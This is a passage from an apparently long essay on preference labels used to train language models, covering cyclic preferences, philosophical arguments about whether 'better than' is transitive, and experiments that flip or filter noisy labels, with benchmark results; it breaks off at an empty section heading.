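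*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* presents this as a way to preserve minority preferences, and proves when it happens. If no pair is exactly tied, the solution is a mixture only when no reply wins a majority against every other. In one example, three replies form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the trained system would always give the fourth. If there are only two replies and raters split 51 to 49, it would always give the more popular one. The method therefore doesn't preserve most disagreements, however deep.

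The same work proves that an overall majority winner becomes rare as the number of replies, n, grows. With three raters, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, under the same assumption about limited differences in weight. The analysis also leaves out a standard part of training that keeps the system close to its starting version, which would preserve some variety in any case.

Mixing replies is also a questionable response to a moral conflict. In the tax example, a user who asked twice could get firm advice to report her friend and then advice to be loyal. Each reply would satisfy some raters, but neither would show her that the question is hard. Reply Z does so by laying out both sides, yet she would get it only 40% of the time at equilibrium.

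### Results on constructed cycles and ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested their General Preference Model on four sets of cyclic preferences built from UltraFeedback. In one set, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The model predicted every comparison correctly in all four sets, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 50% on one set and about 62% on the other three. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can match at most two of the three labels in a cycle. Its 62% is therefore close to the best possible, although Zhang and colleagues describe its results as no better than random guessing.

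The results on ordinary comparisons are much less striking. On RewardBench, a test in which one reply in each pair is known to be better, the average score of a reward model built on Google's small Gemma-2B rose from 74.9% with Bradley-Terry to as much as 82.3% with the more flexible version. A model built on Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B rose from 90.6% to 91.9%. Neither gain came from the safety questions, on which the Gemma model scored 85.7% with Bradley-Terry and 84.2% to 85.5% with the more flexible version.

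*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared all three kinds of reward model on the newer RewardBench 2. In most categories of this benchmark, the model must pick the best of four replies. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Reward model | Gemma, safety | Gemma, average | Llama, safety | Llama, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80.7 | 55.9 | 92.7 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model, 2 numbers | 78.0 | 55.3 | 92.2 | 70.1 |
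| General Preference Model, 4 numbers | 81.1 | 56.4 | 92.2 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid, 2 numbers and a score | 82.0 | 57.6 | 92.9 | 71.0 |
| Hybrid, 4 numbers and a score | 83.8 | 57.1 | 92.7 | 70.7 |

The hybrid's average is 0.6 to 1.7 points above Bradley-Terry's. Changing design details, such as whether scores are capped, moved the hybrid's average by up to 1.1 points, so much of the gain could come from those choices. The paper emphasizes the "Ties" category, whose questions have several correct answers, because the hybrid came first there with both base models. But the reported percentages match a set of 102 questions, which would mean the Llama hybrid beat Bradley-Terry by one question.

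Even a clear gain would not show that the training labels contained cycles. A model that assigns several numbers to each reply has more freedom than a model that assigns one, so it may just be better at learning an ordinary ranking.

### Could these models be fitting noise?

The General Preference Model's flexibility is also the main objection to it. With long enough lists of numbers, it can reproduce any table of win rates, including one that came from coin flips. In the tax example, it used three adjustable quantities (two angles and a multiplier) to fit three win rates, so its perfect match is no evidence that the cycle is real.

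Testing a model on labels it has not seen shows whether it has learned a pattern that carries over to new pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on comparisons that were not in its training data, and it had learned such a pattern. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a related test with four replies per prompt, in which one reply beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75% as the models learned the best reply, which appears in three of the six pairs, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle.

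Both experiments show that such models can learn a stable cycle when the data contain one. But the researchers built the cycles by rule from separate ratings of each quality, so the patterns were stable by design. People's forced choices might not contain patterns this regular.

A test on people would need two rounds of labels. A developer could fit both models to the first round and see which better predicts the second. If the true win rates in the tax example are 70%, 70% and 60%, the cyclic model will predict 67% of new labels correctly and the Bradley-Terry model 60%. Their predictions differ only on X and Z, so the result depends on that pair. If 60% of the first ten labels favored Z by chance and raters actually prefer X 60% of the time, the cyclic model will do worse. A developer would need roughly 150 new labels on X and Z to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 60% preference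 for Z.

In studies of gambles, Birnbaum and, separately, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found evidence that one person can keep repeating a cycle. The moral choices that Regenwetter and colleagues studied were consistent with transitive preferences, so strong and stable moral cycles within one person seem uncommon.

A cycle that survives a second round of judgments could still come from a bias that raters share, such as a preference for longer or more assertive replies. A developer can check for this by rewriting the replies in the same style without changing their advice, then collecting a third round. If the cycle disappears, differences in style caused it.

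## Whether "morally better than" must be transitive

The argument that a cycle must contain a mistake assumes that "morally better than" is transitive. If it is, a developer may say that a cycle contains a mistake even when the rater repeats her judgments and stands by them. If it need not be, all three of her judgments could be true, in which case reversing any of them would make it false.

### The spectrum argument

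The best-known case against transitivity comes from the philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out one of Rachels's examples as a list of 26 experiences, A to Z, in lives of equal length. Experience A is one year of excruciating agony. Each later experience lasts twice as long as the one before it and is slightly less intense, so Z is 2²⁵ years, about 34 million, of a discomfort like that of a hangnail.

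B seems worse than A to many people because it lasts twice as long and is almost as intense. For the same reason C seems worse than B, and so on down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must then be better than Z, so a year of the worst torture imaginable would be better than a very long hangnail. Many people find this impossible to believe and judge Z better than A, so their judgments form a cycle.

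Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* states in general form the three claims on which the argument rests. Any pain is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts much longer. A series of distinguishable pains leads from extreme pain to very mild discomfort. And very mild discomfort for any length of time is preferable to extreme pain for a significant time. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the first two claims don't guarantee a path from extreme pain to very mild discomfort, because the steps might keep shrinking, like those of Achilles chasing the tortoise in Zeno's paradox. Carlson answers that the argument can fix the size of each step, which makes the number of steps finite, and that people can't distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

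Someone who cares only about total pain can avoid the cycle by rejecting the third claim. If intensity falls from 100 to 1 by the same proportion at each of the 25 steps, and total pain is intensity times duration, Z contains over 300,000 times as much pain as A. On this view, a hangnail that lasts 34 million years is worse than the agony.

If every experience on the list is either better or worse than A, people who accept the cycle must also accept an awkward cycle of only three experiences. Since B seems worse than A and Z seems better, there must be two neighbours, perhaps L and M, with L worse than A and M better than A. M is also worse than L, since it lasts twice as long. A year of agony would then be better than 2,048 years of one pain but worse than 4,096 years of a barely milder pain. As Handfield (2014) notes in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Temkin's argument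 implies that three such experiences exist, but Temkin never identifies them.

### Different factors in different comparisons

Temkin and Rachels argue that the cycle arises because different considerations matter for different pairs. Rachels (1998) relies on the principle that pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind. Neighbouring pains differ only in degree, so their durations determine which is worse. A and Z differ in kind, so the milder pain cannot be worse, however long it lasts. On this view, each judgment is correct given the considerations relevant to that pair.

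Temkin connects this to a general view of value, which Nebel describes as the Essentially Comparative View. On this view, for at least some outcomes, either there is no answer to how good the outcome is by itself, or the answer has no special relevance to how it compares with others. The opposing view is that an outcome's value depends only on its own features, and the better of two outcomes is the one with more value. Comparisons of value would then work like comparisons of weight. *Reply to Persson* (Temkin 2014) argues against a version of the opposing view that allows nontransitive betterness, because that version loses many features of practical reasoning that its supporters want to keep.

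Transitivity may fail without a change of factors. According to *Sources of transitivity* (2023), it can fail while values stay fixed, if the values have several dimensions and combine in some way other than addition. The rater in the tax example who picked whichever reply ranked higher on more of her three concerns fits this description, since her concerns stayed the same between questions.

Philosophers also disagree about how much of ethics intransitivity threatens. *Intransitive Ethics* argues that any ethical theory complex enough to be minimally plausible generates intransitive preferences. Temkin's *Rethinking the Good* is more cautious, presenting the loss of transitivity as something people might have to accept, without claiming that they should.

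### Transitivity as a matter of logic

The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity belongs to the logic of comparatives. If one box is heavier than a second, and the second is heavier than a third, we know without weighing them that the first is heavier than the third. Broome thinks the same is true of every comparative, including "better than". If he is right, someone who judges A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A is contradicting herself, whatever her moral views.

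Temkin replies that one sense of "better than" may be transitive as a matter of logic or language, but that the more important sense concerns which outcome a person has most reason to prefer. Those reasons might form a cycle, and the rules of language can't settle whether they do. The wording of a rating task may therefore matter. "Less harmful" is a comparative, so Broome's claim applies directly when raters choose the less harmful reply, but asking which reply they prefer raises Temkin's question about reasons.

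Nebel argues against the cycle without assuming transitivity, relying on the principle that if x is bad and y is worse than x, then y is also bad. His main example combines pleasures and pains in 26 possible lives. Life A has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. In each later life, the pleasure lasts half as long as in the life before and is slightly more intense, while the pain lasts twice as long and is slightly less intense. Life Z has three years of ecstasy and 34 million years of very mild pain.

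By the reasoning behind the original spectrum, each of these lives is worse than the one before, but Z is better than A. Suppose A is bad, because a year of agony outweighs any amount of mild pleasure, and Z is good, because three years of ecstasy outweigh any amount of mild discomfort. B is worse than A, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and repeating this step implies that Z is bad, which contradicts the supposition that Z is good. Defenders of the cycle must therefore reject the principle that anything worse than something bad is bad, or deny that anything is good or bad. Nebel finds both options implausible.

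Temkin rejects the corresponding principle for some other adjectives. He imagines a full head of hair that repeatedly gains many hairs but becomes slightly less evenly covered. It seems hairier after each change, yet it ends up with a large bald spot. Temkin infers that "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. Nebel replies that any factor relevant to the comparison should also be relevant to whether a head is hairy.

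If Nebel's principle is right, a developer can use it to find some mistakes without taking a view on transitivity. In the example about a former partner's private messages, the raters' labels formed a cycle, and separate verdicts marked the refusal safe and the step-by-step instructions unsafe. Under the principle, any reply worse than a harmful one is also harmful, so following the cycle from the unsafe reply implies that the refusal is harmful too. At least one label or verdict must therefore be false. The principle doesn't show that there is a mistake in a cycle among three replies that raters all consider harmless.

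### The money pump

Another defence of transitivity, the money pump argument, appeals to the cost of acting on a cycle. Suppose someone who accepts the judgments in the pain spectrum faces experience Z. She judges Y better, so she pays a dollar to swap Z for Y. She then pays a dollar to swap Y for X, and continues until she reaches A. Since she judges Z better than A, she pays another dollar to return to Z, and is now 26 dollars poorer than when she started.

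Temkin replies that the example shows only that it would be irrational to keep acting on such preferences. Rachels says a rational person would refuse the trades, because accepting them is like throwing money away. Handfield thinks these replies miss the force of the objection. Every experience on the list is worse than some other, so if a person may choose freely from the whole list, a rule to pick an unbeaten option gives her no guidance. She might as well choose at random, and she could end up with a year of agony.

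The money pump is a serious problem for anyone who wants betterness to guide action. It has much less force against a judgment, because a rater who labels pairs trades nothing, and a belief can be true even if acting on it leaves someone worse off. It also doesn't show which judgment in a cycle is false, so a developer can't use it to decide which label to change.

### Doubts about the intuitions

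Defenders of transitivity also have to explain why the judgments in the spectrum are so convincing. One explanation is that people's imagination is unreliable about very long durations. Handfield therefore doubts that anyone can weigh millions of years of a mosquito bite against two years of torture, which casts doubt on the judgment that Z is better than A.

Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, attributes the cycle to similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut in which people comparing two options ignore the respect in which they are similar. Neighbouring pains are almost equally intense, so people compare only their durations. They ignore a small drop in intensity 25 times, and together the drops make up the whole difference between agony and a hangnail. The rater who ignored one-point differences in honesty formed her cycle in the same way. Voorhoeve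 concludes that the judgments may result from bias and can't justify giving up transitivity.

The other main explanation is vagueness. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) compares the spectrum with a line of 1,000 people, each a millimetre shorter than the last, from 2.5 metres down to 1.5. A millimetre never seems to make the difference between tall and not tall, so the last person seems to be tall too. Philosophers agree that this sorites argument is flawed but disagree about what is wrong with it.

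Rachels and Temkin hold that the spectrum argument has a different logical form from a sorites argument. Thomas replies by defining a relation on which one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. In a sequence where each pleasure is slightly weaker but much longer than the last, each seems to outdo the one before, so a barely noticeable pleasure seems to outdo an ecstatic one. This argument has the form of a spectrum argument, but it fails only because "ecstatic" is vague.

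The illusion could arise from a way of weighing pains that draws a line somewhere between awful and bearable. Suppose any awful pain is worse than any bearable one, and duration decides between pains on the same side of the line. The line can fall at any of the 25 steps from A to Z, or there may be no line, which gives 26 possible standards. Each standard ranks all the pains transitively. B is worse than A by every standard except the one that puts the line between them, and the same holds for every other step. Z is better than A by every standard except the one without a line. Each judgment in the cycle is therefore true by 96% of the standards, though no standard makes them all true.

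Hájek and Rabinowicz say that some items in a spectrum are only "almost better" than their neighbours, and that "almost better" can form cycles although "better" can't. They compare the spectrum argument to Condorcet's voting paradox.

These escapes require that, at some step, no increase in duration can make a barely milder pain definitely worse. Otherwise the steps would again add up to a mild discomfort worse than agony. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call this radical indeterminacy, or radical incommensurability if neither pain is worse and they are not equally bad. They consider it a significant drawback that earlier defenders of transitivity had not acknowledged.

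*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a short essay on Temkin's book, makes a simpler argument from error rates. Moral intuitions are noisy, and noise alone would produce about as many cycles as people report, so any particular cycle is best explained as a mistake. This is plausible for a lone cycle in a set of labels but weaker against the spectrum, because random errors would produce cycles in both directions, whereas the cycle runs in the same direction for everyone who finds the spectrum convincing.

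### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A person may give cyclic answers without making a mistake, even if betterness is transitive. This can happen if betterness is incomplete, meaning that for some pairs, neither option is better and they aren't equally good either. Transitivity applies only when one option really is better than another, so it doesn't rule out cyclic answers about such pairs. The philosopher Ruth Chang's small-improvement argument is often used to show that these pairs exist.

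Suppose reply X urges a user to report her friend's tax fraud, reply Y stresses loyalty, and a rater, after careful thought, judges neither better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to X would make it better than Y. Adding a correct link to the tax authority's website makes X slightly better, but the rater still doesn't judge it better than Y. So the original X was not equal to Y. Some philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang holds that they are comparable and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity.

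A forced choice hides this. Suppose the rater always picks X⁺ over X, and flips a coin when two replies are on a par.

| X or Y | Y or X⁺ | Result with X⁺ over X |
|---|---|---|
| X | X⁺ | X⁺, X, Y |
| Y | X⁺ | X⁺, Y, X |
| Y | Y | Y, X⁺, X |
| X | Y | Cycle |

Suppose an annotator always prefers X⁺ to X, considers a third option on a par with both, and picks at random when she has to compare it with either. Her answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as those of someone who answers all three questions at random. But her cycles always run in the same direction, and on a blind repeat she would reverse about half her answers on the two pairs that include the third option and none on X⁺ versus X. The labels in her cycle contradict each other only if each one means "better". If a label means "not worse", all three are true, because "not worse than" isn't transitive when some options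 are on a par. A developer who removes the cycle by reversing X⁺ over X would delete her only real preference among the three options.

Benbaji, in *Parity, Intransitivity, and a Context-Sensitive Degree Analysis of Gradability*, separates the principles that Temkin and Chang challenge. Temkin questions whether A must be better than C when A is better than B and B is better than C. Chang questions whether A must be better than C when A is better than B, and C is good to some degree but *not better* than B. A counterexample to the second principle would be a case where X⁺ is better than X and Y is not better than X, but X⁺ is not better than Y. Rejecting the second principle does not require rejecting the first. Benbaji thinks a context-sensitive account of comparatives can keep both.

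Handfield uses incompleteness to answer the spectrum argument. He imagines a man who won't exchange a bad flu for a longer migraine, or the migraine for the flu, even for a small bonus. The list needs at least two such gaps. If this were the only one, the migraine would be better than the milder end of the list, the milder end better than the torture, and the torture better than the flu, so transitivity would make the migraine better than the flu. Handfield also explains why refusing to trade is sensible. Someone who swaps X⁺ for Y, and then Y for X, ends up with a worse reply than she started with, even though her values contain no cycle.

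Nebel doubts that parity can resolve every spectrum case. If two lives are comparable and only one is bad, the bad one should be worse. In his combined example, each life is by hypothesis worse than the one before it or on a par with it. So if one life is bad, the next must be bad too, and Z is again bad. Vagueness seems to him a better answer there, and Thomas regards vagueness and parity as compatible explanations.

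### What a justified choice leaves behind

Even a correct ranking can leave out something morally important. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams compared conflicts between moral claims with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone who decides which of two conflicting beliefs is false has no reason to go on holding it. But if she gives up one desire for another, the first may survive as regret. Williams thought that moral conflicts are often more like conflicts of desire. A person who rightly breaks a promise to a friend to take a stranger to hospital may still owe the friend an apology and perhaps amends. Philosophers call what survives a moral remainder.

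A pairwise label represents the conflict as one between beliefs. Once the developer has corrected it, the label records only which option won, not the losing option's claim. The label "less harmful" is the same whether the other reply was an insult or a serious appeal to loyalty. Even a perfectly consistent set of labels, with no cycles, loses this information.

Williams takes regret to show that an overridden obligation survives, but some philosophers hold that regret can be fitting even when no obligation remains. For example, a driver who blamelessly injures someone may feel terrible without having done wrong. Both views are compatible with a transitive ranking, because one act can be better than another that still has something in its favor. Williams's argument therefore gives a developer a reason to record what the rater thought was lost, for instance in a short comment beside the label,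 but no reason to keep a cycle.

### Reflective equilibrium

A person who finds a contradiction in her judgments may have good reason to revise them, and the most influential account of how to do so is reflective equilibrium. John Rawls described it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), drawing on Nelson Goodman's account of how people justify rules of logic. A person starts from her considered judgments, those she makes calmly and confidently with nothing to gain from the answer, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may change either one, and she goes back and forth until they fit together.

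In 1979 Norman Daniels distinguished narrow reflective equilibrium, which seeks agreement only between judgments and principles, from wide reflective equilibrium, which also brings in background theories, such as accounts of what persons are or what role morality plays in society. The wide version requires judgments, principles and theories to fit together, and any judgment is open to revision.

The rater with the cycle about tax fraud might resolve it as follows. She explains her choice of Z over X by the principle that an assistant shouldn't make moral decisions for its user. She then imagines a user who asks whether to report a relative for beating a child, and finds that she wants the assistant to urge the report. So she narrows the principle to cases in which nobody is in danger. Tax fraud still falls under it, so she keeps Z over X. But the principle also gives her a reason to choose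 Z over Y, since Y pushes the user towards an answer too. She reverses that label, which removes the cycle.

Constraint-based relabeling resembles Rawls's method in that a MAX-SAT program weighs judgments against rules and can drop either, but the developer supplies the rules and all the weights. The program can't detect a case that the rules fail to cover, or narrow a rule in response. It might happen to make the same change to the tax fraud labels as the rater, but she would have no reason for the change and no guidance on the next case. Rawls's method also requires the person to accept the result, and the confrontation experiments showed that a developer can't assume she will.

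Reflective equilibrium also treats hesitation differently than a forced-choice task does. Rawls set aside judgments made with little confidence, so many of the close calls that produce cycles would not count as considered judgments. The method also does not take transitivity for granted. Temkin weighs it against convictions about particular cases, as he would any other principle, while a program that removes cycles assumes it from the start.

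The main objection to the method, which Richard Brandt made in the 1970s, is that making a set of prejudices fit together doesn't make them credible. Daniels's background theories help to some extent, because they can discredit a judgment on independent grounds. Voorhoeve's explanation of the spectrum does this. A person who learns that her confidence about each small step comes from a shortcut that ignores similar features has a reason to trust that confidence less. An algorithm given only the labels has no comparable evidence.

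Reflective equilibrium is also harder to apply to labels pooled from several people. It describes how one person brings their judgments and principles into agreement, and Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same equilibrium. In the three-camp version of the tax example, nobody holds all three of the majority's judgments, so nobody can give reasons for revising one of them or consent to the change.

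## What repaired labels do to the trained model

Even if no rater can give a reason for changing a label, a developer could defend the change if a model trained on the repaired labels performs better. Several teams have tested this on general preference data by flipping or dropping suspicious labels, then comparing training on the new set with training on the original labels. Most report gains, but a model chose which labels to change, and the tests mostly measure agreement with the majority.

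### Keeping, dropping and flipping

Suppose 100 raters each label one pair, and every pair compares a blunt refusal with one that gives reasons. Seventy raters prefer the refusal with reasons, 30 prefer the blunt one, and nobody mislabels a pair. A Bradley-Terry reward model that treats all the pairs alike will give the refusal with reasons a 70% chance of winning, which is a score gap of 0.85. If the developer flips 20 of the 30 minority labels, the chance rises to 90% and the gap to 2.2. If she drops or flips all 30, only a regularization penalty or the end of training limits the gap.

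The effect on the AI system depends on how firmly training holds it to its starting version. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the standard result that an ideally trained system produces reply y with probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability that the starting system gives y, r(y) is the reply's score, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting system. Suppose the starting system is equally likely to give either refusal. With β = 0.5, it will give the explanation 84% of the time if the developer keeps all the labels, and 99% of the time if she flips 20. With β = 0.1, it will give the explanation more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. Keeping the minority's labels therefore preserves the split in the reward model, but the trained system may hide it anyway.

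### Flipping labels that reward models reject

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ran an early flipping experiment in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with the labels in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score, averaged over the ten models. The strength was 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected reply supplied one. It was 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical questions about a user's running plans. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative strength, so on average the models favored the rejected reply even though they had trained on the opposite label.

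The researchers checked the measure by having GPT-4 label a separate validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They also divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs predicted the validation labels worse than random guessing, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. When the researchers flipped the labels on the weakest 20%, models trained on those pairs did markedly better.

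The selection of these labels would by itself produce the worse-than-random result, so the result doesn't prove that the raters were wrong. Wang and colleagues chose the labels because they contradicted the pattern that the ten models had learned. A model trained only on such labels will learn the reverse pattern, whether the raters slipped, answered at random or held a minority view. GPT-4's answers are more independent evidence, although GPT-4 would also disagree with a rater whose view is rare.

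However, Wang and colleagues also found that reward models trained on the unflipped labels predicted the original human labels in the validation set better than models trained on the flipped ones. They attribute this to overfitting to noise, but learning random errors in one set of pairs can't help a model predict random errors in another. The unflipped labels must have contained some repeatable pattern that flipping removed, which could be a bias raters shared or a standard some of them held.

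Wang and colleagues then trained AI systems with the different reward models and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare the replies. The systems trained after label correction improved clearly on prompts that invited harm, and less on ordinary requests. The researchers suggest that labels on harmful prompts were especially noisy. Raters are also most likely to disagree about what counts as harm on these prompts.

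Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, ran a more direct comparison. They trained one reward model on all 161,000 pairs in the same Anthropic data, then flipped the 25% of labels on which that model preferred the rejected reply. They did the same with a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, flipping 20% of the labels. They then trained a small language model on the original or the flipped labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labels without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's outputs with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts per dataset. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

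| Labels used for training | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels, 25% or 20% flipped | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Labels from the final reward model | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Flipping labels raised the win rate by 4.7 points on the Anthropic data, more than chance variation among 4,000 prompts would explain. The 0.8-point gain on summaries could easily be due to chance. The judge was told to give the ranking that "the majority of humans would give", so a system that had learned the majority's view more firmly had an advantage. The researchers also set β to 0.1 for the Anthropic data, a value at which the system would almost always give the majority's preferred reply, even when raters split 70–30.

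The last row of the table shows the main method. GPT-4o labels the data, a reward model picks out doubtful pairs, and human labels replace GPT-4o's on those pairs. After several rounds, the reward model relabels the whole dataset. The human labels covered only 6% to 7% of the pairs and came from the existing flipped data, which the experiment treated as correct throughout. Some of these "human" labels were therefore decisions by the reward model that had done the flipping. The final labels all follow from one model's scores, so they contain no cycles. On this measure, the most thorough repair gave the best result.

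In both experiments a model decided which labels were wrong, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s reversal of discarded pairs. Neither team asked the original raters again, so neither knows how many of the flipped labels the raters would have kept.

### How much harm random errors do

Researchers can add errors to labels on purpose to estimate how much repair might help. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* did this in 2024 with four datasets and four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their confidence fell much more, with the probabilities they gave to the better reply clustering around 50%.

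A short calculation explains both results. If raters prefer a reply with probability p, and a fraction ε of labels flip at random, the labels favor that reply with probability p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Rearranging gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping 30% of labels at random moves every preference 60% of the way toward an even split, so 90% becomes 66% and 70% becomes 58%. The favored reply stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so with enough data it would not change.

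*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) tested a reward model that learns from graded labels. Raters placed each pair on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and the researchers replaced some labels with random draws from the scale. A random draw reverses a preference only three times in seven, so corrupting 25% of labels reverses about 11% of preferences. The table lists that estimate beside the paper's accuracy scores on two benchmarks.

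| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (estimate) | RewardBench average | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.897 | 0.654 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.885 | 0.655 | 0.839 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.878 | 0.629 | 0.826 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.815 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.452 | 0.398 |

On RewardBench, the safety score fell by only 0.012 at 25% corruption, while the average fell by 0.039. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. On RM-Bench, however, the safety score fell by 0.034 while the average did not fall. Some of the variation is unrelated to noise, since the reasoning score on RewardBench rose from 0.804 to 0.881 when the researchers instead moved every label one step up or down the scale. Safety scores held up under heavy corruption on both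 benchmarks, probably because most safety items are easy, like the request for a singer's address.

Removing random errors gains little if they do little harm. For close calls, flipping labels at random at rate ε has about the same effect as shrinking the dataset to (1 − 2ε)² of its size. At a 10% error rate, close to what blind repeats implied for the disputed kidney pairs, 100,000 labels are about as useful as 64,000 correct ones. Removing every error would then help about two thirds as much as doubling the data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, doubling the data helped most on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. A perfect repair would therefore add about 1.5 to 3 points there and less elsewhere, and a real repair also introduces some mistakes. Repair helps more when errors are more common, and at a 25% error rate, removing them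 all would help as much as doubling the data twice.

It also applies only to random errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues flipped labels by a rule based on features such as reply length, so the errors followed a pattern a model could learn. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on a version of Anthropic's data with large differences between the chosen and rejected replies. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate against the starting model fell from 87% to 34%, which means training had made it worse. On UltraFeedback, the same share of flips lowered the win rate from 67% to 60%. A reward model's tolerance of errors is therefore a poor guide to how the finished system behaves, at least when the errors are systematic.

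### Errors that gather on ambiguous items

Real labeling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. In the kidney study, people wavered mostly on the disputed pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in AI training data, where complex or ambiguous prompts lead to more disagreement. It defines an error rate ρ(x) for each item x, which is the probability that the recorded label is wrong. Older correction methods mostly assume one rate for the whole dataset.

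For moral labels, item-dependent methods are likely to single out the cases where considerations conflict. Different raters will give opposite labels to a pair that sets loyalty against honesty, and to other pairs like it, so a program that looks for labels that differ from those of similar pairs will flag many of these cases.

Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares its label with the model's predictions for replies of similar meaning. It measures the mismatch as the distance in meaning plus the gap between label and prediction. The method then matches only a chosen fraction of the data, keeping the total mismatch as low as possible. The unmatched labels, in effect those that fit worst, have no influence on that step of training.

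Pan and colleagues estimated the noise rates of five datasets using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit replies) | People | 47.8% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
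| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI models | 1.4% |

These figures probably overstate the errors in the first two datasets. Pan and colleagues train on single replies, each with its own rating. Their Anthropic set has 321,600 entries, about twice the number of pairs, so they seem to have split each comparison into one good reply and one bad one. But a rater who picks the better of two excellent replies doesn't think the other is bad. If a reply similar to the losing one won another comparison, the tool may flag one of the two entries although no rater made a mistake. In the two flipping experiments, reward models rejected about 25% of the labels in the same data, so the estimated noise rate depends heavily on the method.

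Xu, Ye and colleagues model the errors explicitly. They assume that a rater first forms a true preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that an outside cause such as distraction or tampering may then flip the label. The probability of a flip, ε, is a logistic function of the replies' lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and how far apart the model scores the two replies. Training maximizes the probability of the observed labels, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the probability that the true preference matches the label, and alternates between estimating ε and p. If ε is below one half, the label counts for less than usual. At one half it has no effect, and above that the system learns the opposite of what the rater chose.

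FA-DPO corrected planted errors well. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the small model reached 70.8% accuracy on clean test pairs, against 51.9% with ordinary DPO. With no labels flipped, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1% against 68.2% for DPO, but their win rates were nearly equal, at 66.9% and 67.0%. Correcting any errors in the original labels therefore improved agreement with the test labels but did not improve the replies, according to the AI judge. The researchers chose how many labels to flip and did not report an estimate of the natural error rate.

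A weakness of the approach is that different combinations of preference and error predict the same labels. If 66% of labels on a certain kind of pair favor honesty, raters may truly favor it 90% of the time and have 30% of their labels flipped, or they may truly favor it 66% of the time and make no errors. The first explanation leads to a system that is confident about honesty, and the second to one that is nearly undecided. Only the assumptions about which features cause errors can separate the two explanations, and ambiguity is likely to go together with long replies and small score gaps under both.

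### Reward models on contested pairs

Research on disagreement supports the second explanation for many items. In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang, Zhilin Wang, Jena Hwang and colleagues (2024) used datasets that preserve each annotator's label to sort the sources of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Most disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that they are noise. For example, two annotators may both read a borderline request carefully and still differ over whether an assistant should refuse it.

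In one study, standard reward models, including Bradley-Terry models, did not distinguish pairs on which annotators agreed from pairs on which a majority had outvoted a minority. The models scored one reply as the clear winner in both cases. AI judges also consistently picked a winner where people were divided. A training set that records only the majority's choice gives a model little information from which to learn the difference.

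### Why standard benchmarks miss the loss

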